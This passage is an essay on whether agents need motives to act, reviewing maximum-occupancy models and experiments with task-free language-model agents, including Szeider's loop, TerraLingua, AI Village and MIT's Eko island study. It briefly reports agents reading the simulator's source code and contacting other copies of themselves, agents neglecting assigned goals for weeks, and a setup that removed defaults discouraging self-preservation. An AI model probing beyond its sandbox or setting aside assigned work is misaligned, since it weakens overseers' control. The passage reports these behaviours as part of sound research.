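In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues defend the theory differently. They argue that to keep surprise low over the long run, an agent has to learn about the world, so it should explore now even if this means more surprise for a while. Sun and Firestone reply that the theory doesn't specify how long the long run is. The theory also has trouble explaining why a terminally ill person would finally take an exciting trip, since that person has little time left to benefit from better predictions.

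The dispute continues. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the dark-room objection in a recent book, and a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers it much as Friston did.

Whether a desire or an expectation gets an animal out of the room matters less here, and Van de Cruys and colleagues say that there is no essential difference between the two on their account. In the two-room example, agents in the same room behave differently because of their built-in expectations, so these expectations function as motivations. An agent that encodes the state of being fed and acts to bring it about even has a represented goal. Friston's reply may well solve the dark-room problem, but it gives the agent something very like a motive for leaving.

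### Maximising the variety of future paths

Another proposal does without both tasks and preferred sensations. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, suggest that agents act to keep their future actions and situations as varied as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle, and *Nature Communications* published their paper in 2024. The agent chooses its policy to maximise the value of its current state, s:

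V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ))]

E is the average over possible futures, and t counts the steps from now. H is entropy, a measure of variety that equals −Σ p ln p for a set of probabilities p. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. α and β weight the two entropies, and γ discounts later steps, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

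Suppose β is 0, α is 1 and γ is 0.9. An agent that always chooses among nine moves with equal probability gains ln 9, or about 2.2, at each step. Over an unlimited future, this is worth 2.2/(1 − 0.9), or about 22. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its future is worth 0. The agent therefore avoids dying, although the formula has no term for survival.

With these settings, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state the action leads to. If two moves lead to states worth 20, the agent is equally likely to choose either. If the agent is nearly out of energy, one move might lead to food and a state worth 20, while the other leads to starvation and a state worth 0. The agent is then e^18, or about 66 million, times as likely to go to the food. The same rule therefore makes the agent wander randomly when it is safe and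 go directly to food when it is starving.

In one of the simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent lived in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner. It could move in eight directions or stay still, and it lost one unit of energy per step. The occupancy agent explored all four rooms but went almost straight to food when its energy was low. An agent with a reward for food mostly stayed near one source, and an agent that moved at random starved before it had explored much.

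In another simulation, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle to clear the way, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time. An occupancy agent that controlled a pole on a cart swung it from side to side as if dancing, and a four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin.

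When β is above 0, random events around the agent can attract it, much as the noisy television does. But agents that gave enough weight to the future avoided a room where their moves had random results, because they could not rely on getting food there. In a simulation with a pet behind a fence, an agent with β at 1 kept the fence open nearly all the time, compared with about half the time when β was 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent may simply have been attracted by the pet's random movements, since the pet's position was part of what it observed.

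*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to agents that are unsure about their surroundings. Two places in a small grid might contain food, but an agent had to go to each place to find out. Occupancy agents moved back and forth between the two. Agents based on active inference, the account of action that goes with Friston's theory, mostly stayed near one, even though the only preference the researchers had given them was to avoid running out of energy.

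### Does "reward-free" mean unmotivated?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call their approach reward-free, meaning that it has no outside reward. They describe variety as an intrinsic reward and say that the approach implicitly includes a survival instinct. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the agents look goal-directed only because of this instinct. Kiefer seems right about these simulations, since their designers decided that an agent without energy can only stay put, which makes food worth looking for.

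Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that in open space with few constraints, maximising variety amounts to a random walk. So an agent that could not starve or get trapped would still move, but in no particular direction. An agent without the objective also moves, as the random agent did until it starved. The loop starts each action, and the objective and the danger of starving steer the agent.

The agent is still motivated in the relevant sense, because it wanders when it has plenty of energy and heads for food from the same place when it has little. But it has no target state. A homeostatic agent at its set point gains nothing by acting until its needs grow again, while an occupancy agent can always gain from more variety.

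It is harder to say whether the agent has a represented goal. It calculates the value of each state from what it could do afterwards and uses those values to choose its actions, which is much more than *E. coli* does. But the values measure how much variety lies ahead and don't specify an outcome the agent is trying to reach. Someone who holds the goal-first claim could count "having many options later" as a goal, though a very general one.

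## Language-model agents told they have no task

Learning agents keep acting because a program draws an action for them at every step. A language model stops at the end of each reply, so it needs a similar program to keep it going. In a loop, the program sends the model text, carries out any action the model writes down, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Most agents built this way are given a task, and the loop ends when the task is done. Researchers have also run agents in such a loop without assigning a task, to see what they would do.

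### Ten cycles with nothing to finish

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) used a loop that kept running after the agent finished something. In each cycle the model could reason, use its tools and then write a final response. The program passed this response back to the model as a private note, not to a user, and immediately started the next cycle.

The agent had two kinds of tool. One was a memory where it could write, read, search and delete notes, which lasted from cycle to cycle. The other sent messages to a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. The agent could not run code or affect anything outside the experiment.

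Szeider ran six models from 2025 three times each, with ten cycles per run. All 18 runs produced sustained activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns.

In seven runs the agent invented a project and worked on it like an engineer. One o3 agent chose ant colonies, whose chemical trails have inspired methods for finding short routes through a network. It proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, analysed a simple case with two routes and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it worked through the code in its reasoning and found four bugs.

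In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself, and then decided to predict only the general kind of action it would take.

The remaining seven runs were philosophical. One Opus agent started with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity. It later drew a connection to Gödel's theorems in logic, which the operator questioned. The agent admitted that it tended to prefer attractive connections over rigorous ones and turned to scientific theories of consciousness.

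| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Three of the six models, GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1, each repeated a single pattern in all three of its runs. If the pattern had nothing to do with the model, any given model would have had about a 9% chance of three matching runs (74 of the 816 possible sets of three from the 18 runs match), so chance alone would be unlikely to produce three such models.

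Szeider also kept the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, between 0 and 0.2. Repeated runs at such low settings tend to resemble each other, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok ran at temperature 0 and still showed all three patterns.

No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools, tried to keep running after its session or expressed unhappiness about existing in cycles. The lack of attempts to keep running is weak evidence, because the agents had no tool that could have prolonged a run. But they could easily have asked the operator for more tools.

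### How much came from the model?

Szeider describes the behaviour as unprompted. In a lecture about the experiment, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) put it more strongly, saying that with no task, goal or audience, "whatever emerges comes from the model".

This is a fair explanation of the differences between models, since all six received the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before anything else), but it explains much less of what the runs had in common. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. In effect, Szeider had assigned the agents the task of finding something to explore, and companies train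 these models to follow instructions.

The prompt may also have suggested some of the subjects. Each agent read in it that it existed in cycles and kept memories between them, an obvious starting point for reflections on identity. Eleven of the 18 runs were about the agent itself. The operator's replies also suggested subjects. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

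The models that wrote to the operator most were also the ones that studied themselves. Their interest in themselves may have led them to ask more questions, or the operator's answers may have encouraged that interest. The experiment can't show which, because the operator was available in every run.

Every agent settled into a routine of reflecting and planning. At least part of this routine was built in, because the program carried each cycle's output into the next through a template for reflection and planning, though Szeider also counts the routine as spontaneous.

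The program started every cycle, and it would call an agent again even if the agent had written that it was finished. This had the same effect as a continuation prompt, an automatic message that makes a language model produce another turn after it has stopped. The agents stayed active for ten cycles because Szeider had set the program to run for ten.

Models have default subjects even without an instruction to explore. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal prompts that mentioned no topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27% of the time and mathematics 25% of the time. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, DeepSeek often produced religious text, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. This supports Szeider's view that models differ in their tendencies. However, the text often broke down into repeated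 phrases rather than developing into anything like a ten-cycle project. Szeider's instructions and memory tool probably helped a good deal to sustain the activity.

Szeider's results give little reason to rely on the agents' own reports of their motives, such as the Gemini agent's statement after its failed prediction that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to consult its notes first. When the models rated how much experience an agent had on a ten-point scale, the same record could receive anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

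In a later experiment, Szeider gave agents an impossible task and had them rate how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. The ratings rose as the failures mounted, then fell by an average of 1.17 points after an agent used a non-functional tool described as clearing its "internal buffers". A tool with a neutral description had little effect. The reports may have been false, or the description may have changed something inside the model. In either case, an agent's statement that it felt a pull may reflect the wording it was given more than anything that made it act.

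### The same world with different encouragement

Changing only the wording is a better way to find out what it contributes. *TerraLingua* (2026) did this with simulated societies of 20 agents, all running on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid with scarce food. Each started with 50 units of energy, lost one unit per step, and died when it ran out or after 100 steps. Agents could eat, share or steal energy, send messages, and reproduce. They could also leave short texts, called artifacts, such as notes, maps or proposed rules, for others to find and edit.

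The researchers varied the last paragraph of the system prompt. One version omitted it, so the agents received only the physical rules and a list of actions. The usual version gave minimal encouragement, telling the agent that it had no set goal and could choose its own, such as exploring, surviving, cooperating or fighting. The third described the agent as "driven by a desire to create and innovate". Each version ran five times with different random seeds, for up to 3,000 steps.

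| Final paragraph | Average life of the population (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Minimal encouragement | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| Call for creativity | 107.8 | 9.62 |

The call for creativity led agents to spend their time writing and revising artifacts and to neglect food and reproduction. Their populations lasted 107.8 steps on average, and since no founder could live past step 100, there was hardly any second generation.

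Minimal encouragement made little difference to survival, and the 5% gap could easily be chance with five runs of each kind. But the agents made more than twice as many artifacts when the prompt told them that they had no set goal and could choose one. This statement apparently encouraged them to do more than stay alive.

In the first row's condition, which *TerraLingua* calls "no motivation", the prompt still gave the agent possible motives, so the row doesn't show what agents do without motivation. The prompt introduced the agent as an "autonomous living being" and explained how it could die. As in Masumori and Ikegami's survival experiment, the agent saw its energy level as a number and could draw its own conclusions. It also received a personality, consisting of scores for traits including curiosity, dominance and the drive to reproduce, and was told that these traits determined how it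 acted.

Another condition removed the personality but kept the minimal encouragement, and no condition removed both. In every condition, the agent had to choose an action at each step, although it could choose to stay where it was.

The agents given only the physical rules still built on one another's artifacts. Their longest chain of artifacts derived from earlier ones averaged 152 links, compared with 175 under minimal encouragement. These lengths are approximate because another language model inferred which artifact had influenced which. An explicit call to action is therefore unnecessary for complicated activity in this world. The experiment does not show how much of that activity would remain without energy, death and personality.

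### Choosing a goal on request

Some experimenters ask the agent to choose its own goal. The AI Village gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. Its organisers usually set a common goal, such as raising money for charity. On 6 October 2025, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), an organiser instead encouraged each agent to choose a goal for the week and asked the agents to begin each day by stating their current goal. The organiser ruled out making documents or spreadsheets and reporting supposed bugs, because the agents had been doing a lot of both.

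Claude Sonnet 4.5 made computer-generated art and finished six pieces. GPT-5 archived AI research papers and carefully checked each file. The o3 agent spent the week on a program to fetch NASA's daily astronomy picture and never quite got it working. Claude Opus 4.1 compared online learning sites. On the third day the organiser had to remind the agents to pursue their own goals and stop waiting around. Having chosen a goal, then, did not reliably keep them busy. (These details come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes.)

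Opus 4.1 had turned to philosophy in all three of Szeider's runs. In the Village, where it had access to the internet, it reviewed websites, drafted a framework for AI ethics and built a timeline of AI history. This is only one run, but it suggests that a model's apparently fixed tendency can depend heavily on what else there is to do. GPT-5 was more consistent, organising material in both settings.

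The organisers tried again from 8 to 12 December. They asked the agents for an entirely new goal and suggested emptying the email inbox as a side-quest (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took up the suggestion and built elaborate systems for managing their contacts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 corresponded with people about philosophy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the Village's activity. Two Gemini agents catalogued supposed computer faults, then changed course when an organiser explained that most of these were the agents' own mistakes.

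The weeks with assigned goals reveal more about the models' own tendencies. In their review of 2025, the organisers of the AI Village report that o3 and GPT-5 were notorious for neglecting those goals and working on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. The instructions can't explain this behaviour because they called for other work, but accumulated memory might. The Village runs one continuing copy of each model, and a habit recorded in that copy's notes can lead it to repeat the habit.

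Memory may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which never complained in Szeider's runs, published a plea for help in the Village. For two weeks it had mistaken its own misplaced clicks for signs that it was trapped. The organisers say such episodes prove that a behaviour can happen, but they caution against generalising from them.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) made choosing a goal part of the agent's loop. Their agent used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and could read and write files. They instructed it to propose a task if no user gave it one. It then solved the task and could store notes for later runs. They also encouraged it to be curious in the system prompt, and the program inserted reminders at key moments, such as when it was time to generate a task.

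In repeated unsupervised runs, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for recognising square numbers. It solved these tasks well, but they are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues think it was repeating patterns from its training text. It did not look through the files around it unless the prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. If it did not record that it had finished a task, it was likely to set itself the same task again.

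Burda and colleagues gave their learning agents a curiosity reward that made repetition less attractive. The word "curious" in a prompt has no such mechanism behind it, so the agent that Nachkov and colleagues studied could avoid repeating itself only by consulting its notes. It chose the most varied tasks when they encouraged it to record each task, what it did and how the task turned out. These are informal observations of one small model, and a stronger one might well choose more interesting tasks.

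The agent partly fits the goal-first claim, because it represented a goal in words before it began to solve anything. But writing down that goal was also an action, and it followed an instruction to propose a task, not an earlier goal of the agent's own. Even if that instruction counts as the first goal, it came from the experimenters.

### Busy but idle

A much larger test found far less initiative. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put agents in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. The files contained problems to solve, including overdue decisions and figures that did not match. Ten models received one of three short prompts: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." or "You have no assigned task." Each run lasted up to 50 turns, but the agent could end it sooner with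 a `finish` action.

In 80.3% of the 1,800 runs with these prompts, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. In 18.7% of runs, it produced an artifact or a task of its own, compared with 86% when the prompt asked for a short summary of the files. Kozachek and Srivastava call the unproductive runs idle, though the agents in them nearly always read the records and often reread files. These agents could have stopped but mostly continued by default, without settling on anything to achieve.

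In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. These agents somewhat resemble patients with auto-activation deficit, who can do a great deal once somebody asks them to. The comparison is limited because those patients may sit still for hours, whereas the loop kept these agents running. The agents also couldn't ask anyone questions, so a run in which an agent would have asked for guidance counted as idle.

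Results again varied more between models than between prompts. The share of productive runs ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, though much of Apertus-8B's output was generic filler. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that Szeider also tested, was productive in 32% of runs. It typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped.

Szeider's three runs with the same model all became long inquiries. Szeider's prompt encouraged exploration more strongly, which may partly explain this contrast. But those agents also had little to examine besides their own notes, and they could not stop. Most of the ten models in the newer study were small or over a year old when it appeared, so its low rates may not apply to the best current agents.

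Small changes in wording had large effects on some results. In the education files, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the prompt "Do what you want." When Kozachek and Srivastava reworded the prompt in two ways that kept its meaning, the figure was 0% with one and 100% with the other. The general pattern was more stable. Qwen still mostly read without writing, and Llama-3.1-8B kept producing generic files. The effect of wording is a reason to be wary of any precise figure for how often a model acts "on its own".

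Kozachek and Srivastava compared these runs with earlier ones in a nearly empty folder to see whether agents began more easily when there was something to work on. Of the earlier runs, 16.0% were productive, so adding real problems made no clear difference overall. There was also no clear difference when the prompt pointed the agents towards the problems without naming a task: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing."

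Instructions can also hold activity back. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. Each had a monthly budget, and an agent that used it up counted as dead. The underlying platform's default text presented the agent as an assistant and discouraged self-preservation, and its agents normally stayed silent unless addressed. The team removed or reversed these defaults.

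Over time, the agents moved from reacting to messages towards starting things themselves. The team also added tools and processes throughout the deployment, often at an agent's request, so it is hard to say how much the change in text contributed.

A timer woke the agents at intervals. Early on, the interval was five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. Each restart gave it a chance to act, but most of the time it had nothing it was disposed to do. Szeider's agents also restarted repeatedly, but under an instruction that ruled out sleeping.

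### Can an instruction be a motive?

Whether these agents had a motive depends partly on what counts as part of the agent, since a motivation has to be internal. In *TerraLingua*, agents with the same abilities in the same kind of world either starved while writing artifacts or lived on for generations, depending on one paragraph of text. That paragraph was a powerful motivation if it was part of the agent, but a stimulus, like a request from another person, if it was part of the surroundings.

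The paragraph can reasonably be counted as part of the agent. The model's parameters do not change during a run, so any difference between agents has to come from the text they receive. The paragraph is present at every step and influences every choice, as a temperament might. But somebody else wrote it, and the agent could not change it. The case is stronger for the notes that Szeider's agents kept, because the agents wrote them for themselves and could revise them.

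Even if a standing instruction counts as motivation, it differs from hunger in that nothing the agent does can satisfy it. An instruction to explore is just as strong after ten cycles of exploring as it was at the start, which may be one reason why these agents rarely stop acting.

Removing such a motive would require a bare prompt and an agent that is free to stop. Kozachek and Srivastava came closest, and their agents mostly kept reading to no apparent purpose. This partly supports the view that the loop alone can keep an agent active and that instructions mainly direct the activity. A defender of the motivation-first claim could answer that training had already given the models a disposition to keep responding, which no change of prompt would remove. The defender would then need to explain how this disposition differs from the ability to produce text. Otherwise the claim becomes true by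 definition, as it did under McFarland's definition of motivation.

Removing the encouragement from an otherwise highly active agent would also help. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of coding agents left alone on a simulated island, reports on five extra agents run with a reduced system prompt and without the file that described their disposition.

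## A coding agent left for thirty hours on a simulated island

Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and their colleagues at MIT ran those five agents as a check on a larger experiment. In the main runs of *Is this machine playing?*, thirteen copies of an agent named Eko each spent thirty hours alone on a simulated island with no task. Eko was Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, running on the model Claude Opus 4.7. Szeider's agents could only keep notes and send messages, but Eko also had a body and things to move around.

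The island is about 110 metres across, with rocky platforms of different heights. The tallest, the Spire, is too high to reach by jumping from the platform below it. The island also has twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The rock produces new cubes when it lands hard enough, a feature the team added to see whether the agents would discover it.

Eko receives a list of every object's position, size and colour instead of pictures, and acts by typing one of six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place or throw. If it walks off the edge, it reappears at the centre, but an object that falls into the sea is gone until the next reset.

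Every hour, the program clears Eko's conversation and returns the island to its starting state, but it does not change Eko's folder of files. The folder holds a log of past events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs Eko has written. At the start of the next hour, the program adds the knowledge file and a one-line summary of each past event to Eko's instructions.

### Agent 9's thirty hours

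Agent 9 spent much of its first hour trying to climb the Spire. It kept getting stuck against the rocks, so it gave up and set eight cubes in a circle around its starting point, with the ring in the middle. In the second hour it went back to the Spire. It had written in its notes that the rock was impossible to place, but it tried again to place it and succeeded. It used the rock as a step, stacked cubes on top and jumped to the summit.

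In the fourth hour the agent decided to spell its name in cubes. The three letters took 31 cubes, so it had to throw the rock repeatedly to make 19 more. In the fifth hour it threw the ring to see how far it would go and lost it in the sea, then built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Next it planned to put a cube on the Spire, but decided that the trips would take too long and put cubes on three lower peaks instead.

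Agent 9 tried basketball in the tenth hour. It laid the ring on a ridge as a hoop and threw two cubes through it from below, but a longer shot missed. When it tried a dunk from above, the cube came to rest in the ring instead of falling through. It then gave up basketball and tried to build the tallest tower it could inside the ring. The tower collapsed at three pieces, and Agent 9 left the fallen pieces where they were and called them a shrine.

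Later it mostly made patterns on the ground. It built a sundial, though it noted that the island has no shadows. It then made a star, a hexagram, an octagon and several constellations, often choosing a shape by checking which ones it had not yet made. In the last hour it began a "World Tree" of stacked cubes, which collapsed under the weight of its ring. It renamed the remains a "Halo Compass" and finished that.

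Agent 9 usually wrote down what it was about to make and corrected its actions when a cube landed in the wrong place. It therefore had goals that it represented, though most lasted an hour or less.

The hourly reset also serves as a control. The island and the opening message were the same every hour, so differences between hours had to come from Eko's files or from chance in the model's choice of words. The files count as motivation to the extent that they caused those differences. They also helped Eko avoid repeating itself.

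### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the team gave each agent four tasks, with one hour and a fresh copy of the island for each task. Thirteen new agents with empty memory files attempted the same tasks.

| Result | Experienced agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects put on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
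| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | more than half |

Twelve cubes are only enough for two five-block towers, so to build a third, an agent has to make more cubes with the rock. Nearly all the experienced agents had discovered how. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as 8 to 2, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. One new agent made the discovery by accident during the test. It had built two towers, written that this was the maximum, and gone off to explore when it noticed an extra cube near the rock. It went on to build five towers.

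The team tested whether these skills depended on the notes by editing copies of three agents' files and running each version five times on each task. Without any mention of making cubes with the rock, Agent 2 built an average of two towers, down from six, and its scores on the other tasks did not change. Agent 1 had learned to throw while jumping. Without its note about this, it took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it did better at getting many objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

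On the fourth task, building the tallest single tower, experienced agents did about as well as new ones, though two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any new agent. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the team deleted this false belief, the agent built taller towers.

Agent 12 had noted that jumping was useless for climbing, although other agents climbed by jumping all the time. It never got onto a raised platform, either in its thirty hours or in the tests. This belief may also have influenced its goals, since it spent most of its time drawing figures on the ground with cubes, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

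Six agents discovered something about the island that the team did not know. Agent 1 threw a block straight up during a jump, expecting it to reach about 26 metres, and it reached 32. The agent guessed that a thrown block picks up some of the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should peak lower than one made while standing still, even though it starts higher. The standing throw had reached 19.6 metres, and the falling throw reached 16.3.

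The guess was right. In the island's code, a thrown block's velocity is

v = sd + 6u + 0.35b

where s is the chosen speed, up to 10 metres per second, d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up and b is the velocity of the thrower's body. A body rising at 10 metres per second therefore adds 3.5 to the block's upward speed, and a body falling at that speed takes away 3.5. The last term was there because the AI model that wrote the code had added it without being asked. Agent 1 could not have set out to find this rule. It took on the goal of explaining the extra height only after a throw had surprised it.

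In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos called the better test results causal evidence that Eko's play shares some mechanisms with human and animal play. The results don't fully support this, because the new agents had no experience, so the comparison can't separate the effect of play from the effect of spending thirty hours on the island. Agents that spent the time on assigned exercises might have learned as much. Deleting notes is good evidence that the skills were stored in the notes, but this would be true however the agents had acquired those skills.

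### What kept the agents going

The program opened each hour with a one-word message, "Begin". Eko acted for a while, but often signalled that it was done and ended its turn. Whenever it did, the program sent a continuation prompt: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

Eko could issue many commands before ending a turn, so one message might be enough for a whole project. Some projects began only after Eko had apparently finished. Agent 9 had already declared its fifth hour over when it decided to put cubes on the peaks. An agent running on another model, Kimi K2.6, twice declared its last hour finished, but after another prompt to continue, it set off to put the ring on top of a mountain. These projects would presumably not have happened without the prompts.

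A continuation prompt did not always get Eko to act on the island. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, Agent 9 wrote that it was "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and answered the next few prompts with a single dot, which is about as close as a model in a loop can get to doing nothing. Other agents had similar spells. The loop kept Eko responding, but whether it acted depended on something else.

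When the team let a session run on, summarising the conversation whenever it grew too long, Eko became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Clearing the conversation every hour helped. The team gives no figures, but the decline suggests that a standing instruction can lose its effect even if its wording never changes. One possible reason is that a language model tends to continue patterns in its text, so a page of dots makes another dot more likely.

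What an agent does also depends on what else is available to do. In early runs, before the team sealed Eko off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the island's source code or found other copies of Eko and began interacting with them. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

### Removing the curious personality

In Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026), Cloos said the team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see what agents do when nobody tells them what to do. But the instructions in the main runs were not neutral. They introduced Eko as a being living in its world, and a file named SOUL.md described it as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring.

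The five extra agents ran without SOUL.md. Their prompt gave only the location of their folder, a note that the folder would last between sessions, and a way to look up the available commands. The team found no clear difference in the range of activities between these agents and the original thirteen. This is fairly good evidence that the model didn't need to be described as curious to find things to do.

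It is weaker evidence that the description had no effect. Five runs could easily miss a moderate difference, and the comparison counted only kinds of activity from a fixed list. An agent that rested twice as much, or gave up its projects less readily, could have produced the same result.

These runs also kept "Begin", the continuation prompt and the memory files, which were blank except for instructions. The knowledge file included instructions to label unproven ideas as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. This may partly explain why Norelli told Infobae that Eko had a rather scientific attitude.

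### The same instructions with other models

The team also ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, all with the full prompt and SOUL.md. These agents' activities were much less varied. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground.

The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. One of them, described in its instructions as easily bored, had put four cubes near the edges of the island as markers. Every reset returned the cubes to the centre, and the agent carried them back in 29 consecutive sessions, walking about 400 metres each time, although only checking programs it had written itself used the markers. Another agent, also described as easily bored, decided in its second hour to leave the island's objects alone. It never handled one again and spent much of the remaining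 time inventing rules for its own files and programs.

Claude kept its variety without the description, and giving GPT-5.5 the description did not produce the same variety. Both results suggest that the model, and therefore probably its training, mattered more than the wording. The comparison is confounded, though, because each model ran in its own company's coding program, with that program's default instructions.

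### Goals for the sake of the activity

People usually act to reach a goal, but in a game they often take on a goal for the sake of the activity. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could put it there by hand. The golfer accepts the goal, and the rules that make it harder to reach, in order to play golf. The philosopher Bernard Suits made this willingness to take on unnecessary obstacles part of his definition of playing a game.

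The MIT team argues that many of Eko's goals were of this kind, giving form to an activity that Eko pursued for its own sake. If the team is right, Eko's represented goals steered it but do not explain why it was active in the first place. It would have taken up a goal to have something to do. This would fit the motivation-first claim better than the goal-first claim, because an inclination to be doing something is a diffuse motivation.

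Some episodes fit this description well. Agent 9 repeatedly crossed its patterns by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground, although it could have walked alongside. Agent 10 recorded 50 rounds of juggling two cubes, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw needs to rise and fall. Its program had been grabbing each cube again just after letting go. The agent corrected the record and tried again with proper waits, completing ten rounds in 30.7 seconds. Eko's instructions included correcting false beliefs, so the correction is little evidence of play, but the agent had no instruction to juggle again under a stricter rule.

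The team also sees a sign of play in how easily Eko gave up its goals. This is less convincing, because Agent 9 often dropped a goal when it got stuck, and people also do that at work. Other goals were quite persistent. Agent 1 kept coming back to the Spire over five hours until it reached the top.

To go beyond selected examples, the team had a language model read the records of 23 runs and list every episode with at least one sign of play. It found 682 episodes, with averages of about 38 per run for Claude, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. In Szeider's results, different models gave the same record very different ratings for experience, which is a reason for caution about these counts.

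The judge also broke an instruction to list an episode only if Eko's body did something on the island. The entries for one GPT-5.5 agent include a campaign to delete leftover program files, and a rule that two example commands must stand next to each other in its documentation. In summarizing the second, the judge wrote that Eko worked on this instead of wandering around the island.

The criteria also do not reliably distinguish a game from a chore. The judge counted the 29 rounds of replacing markers as play because the agent had invented the rule, kept changing how it carried the cubes and gave them a meaning. But a compulsion could have the same features. Two of Laplane's patients with auto-activation deficit also had repetitive habits, which nobody considered games.

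In a separate analysis, Claude Opus 5 scored the playfulness of three Claude models without knowing which was which. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. However, the score is a total across an agent's episodes, so a busier agent gets a higher score even if its episodes are no more playful.

The judges also relied on Eko's own words to interpret what it did. Without its comments, nothing would identify the heart-shaped arrangement of cubes as a memorial to the lost ring. A cognitive scientist at Berkeley, quoted in UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, was impressed by the behaviour but said the paper does not establish that the models are playing. The team leaves open whether Eko enjoys anything.

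Eko may also have learned from human writing what a person alone on an island would do. The team replies that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned techniques that worked there. This is a good answer for the techniques but a weaker one for the goals. Basketball, sundials and constellations all come from human culture, so training probably supplied most of the ideas about what to do.

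The continuation prompt could also explain why Eko kept choosing goals. Like Szeider's instruction to explore, it was a request, and inventing a project is a sensible way to comply. Eko may therefore have chosen goals to satisfy the request, without pursuing the activity for its own sake. Letting Eko end the run, as Kozachek and Srivastava let their agents do, would test this. If it kept building when it could have stopped for good, the case for play would be much stronger. Eko ended its turn so often that it might well have stopped early.

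## Assistants that wait to be asked, and the dispute over whether AI wants anything

Most people who use a language model ask for something, read the reply and close the window, without ever sending a continuation prompt. The assistant does nothing more for them until they write again. Developers have found ways to make assistants start work without a request. This is relevant to an older argument about whether AI systems want anything, and why one would act if nobody asked it to.

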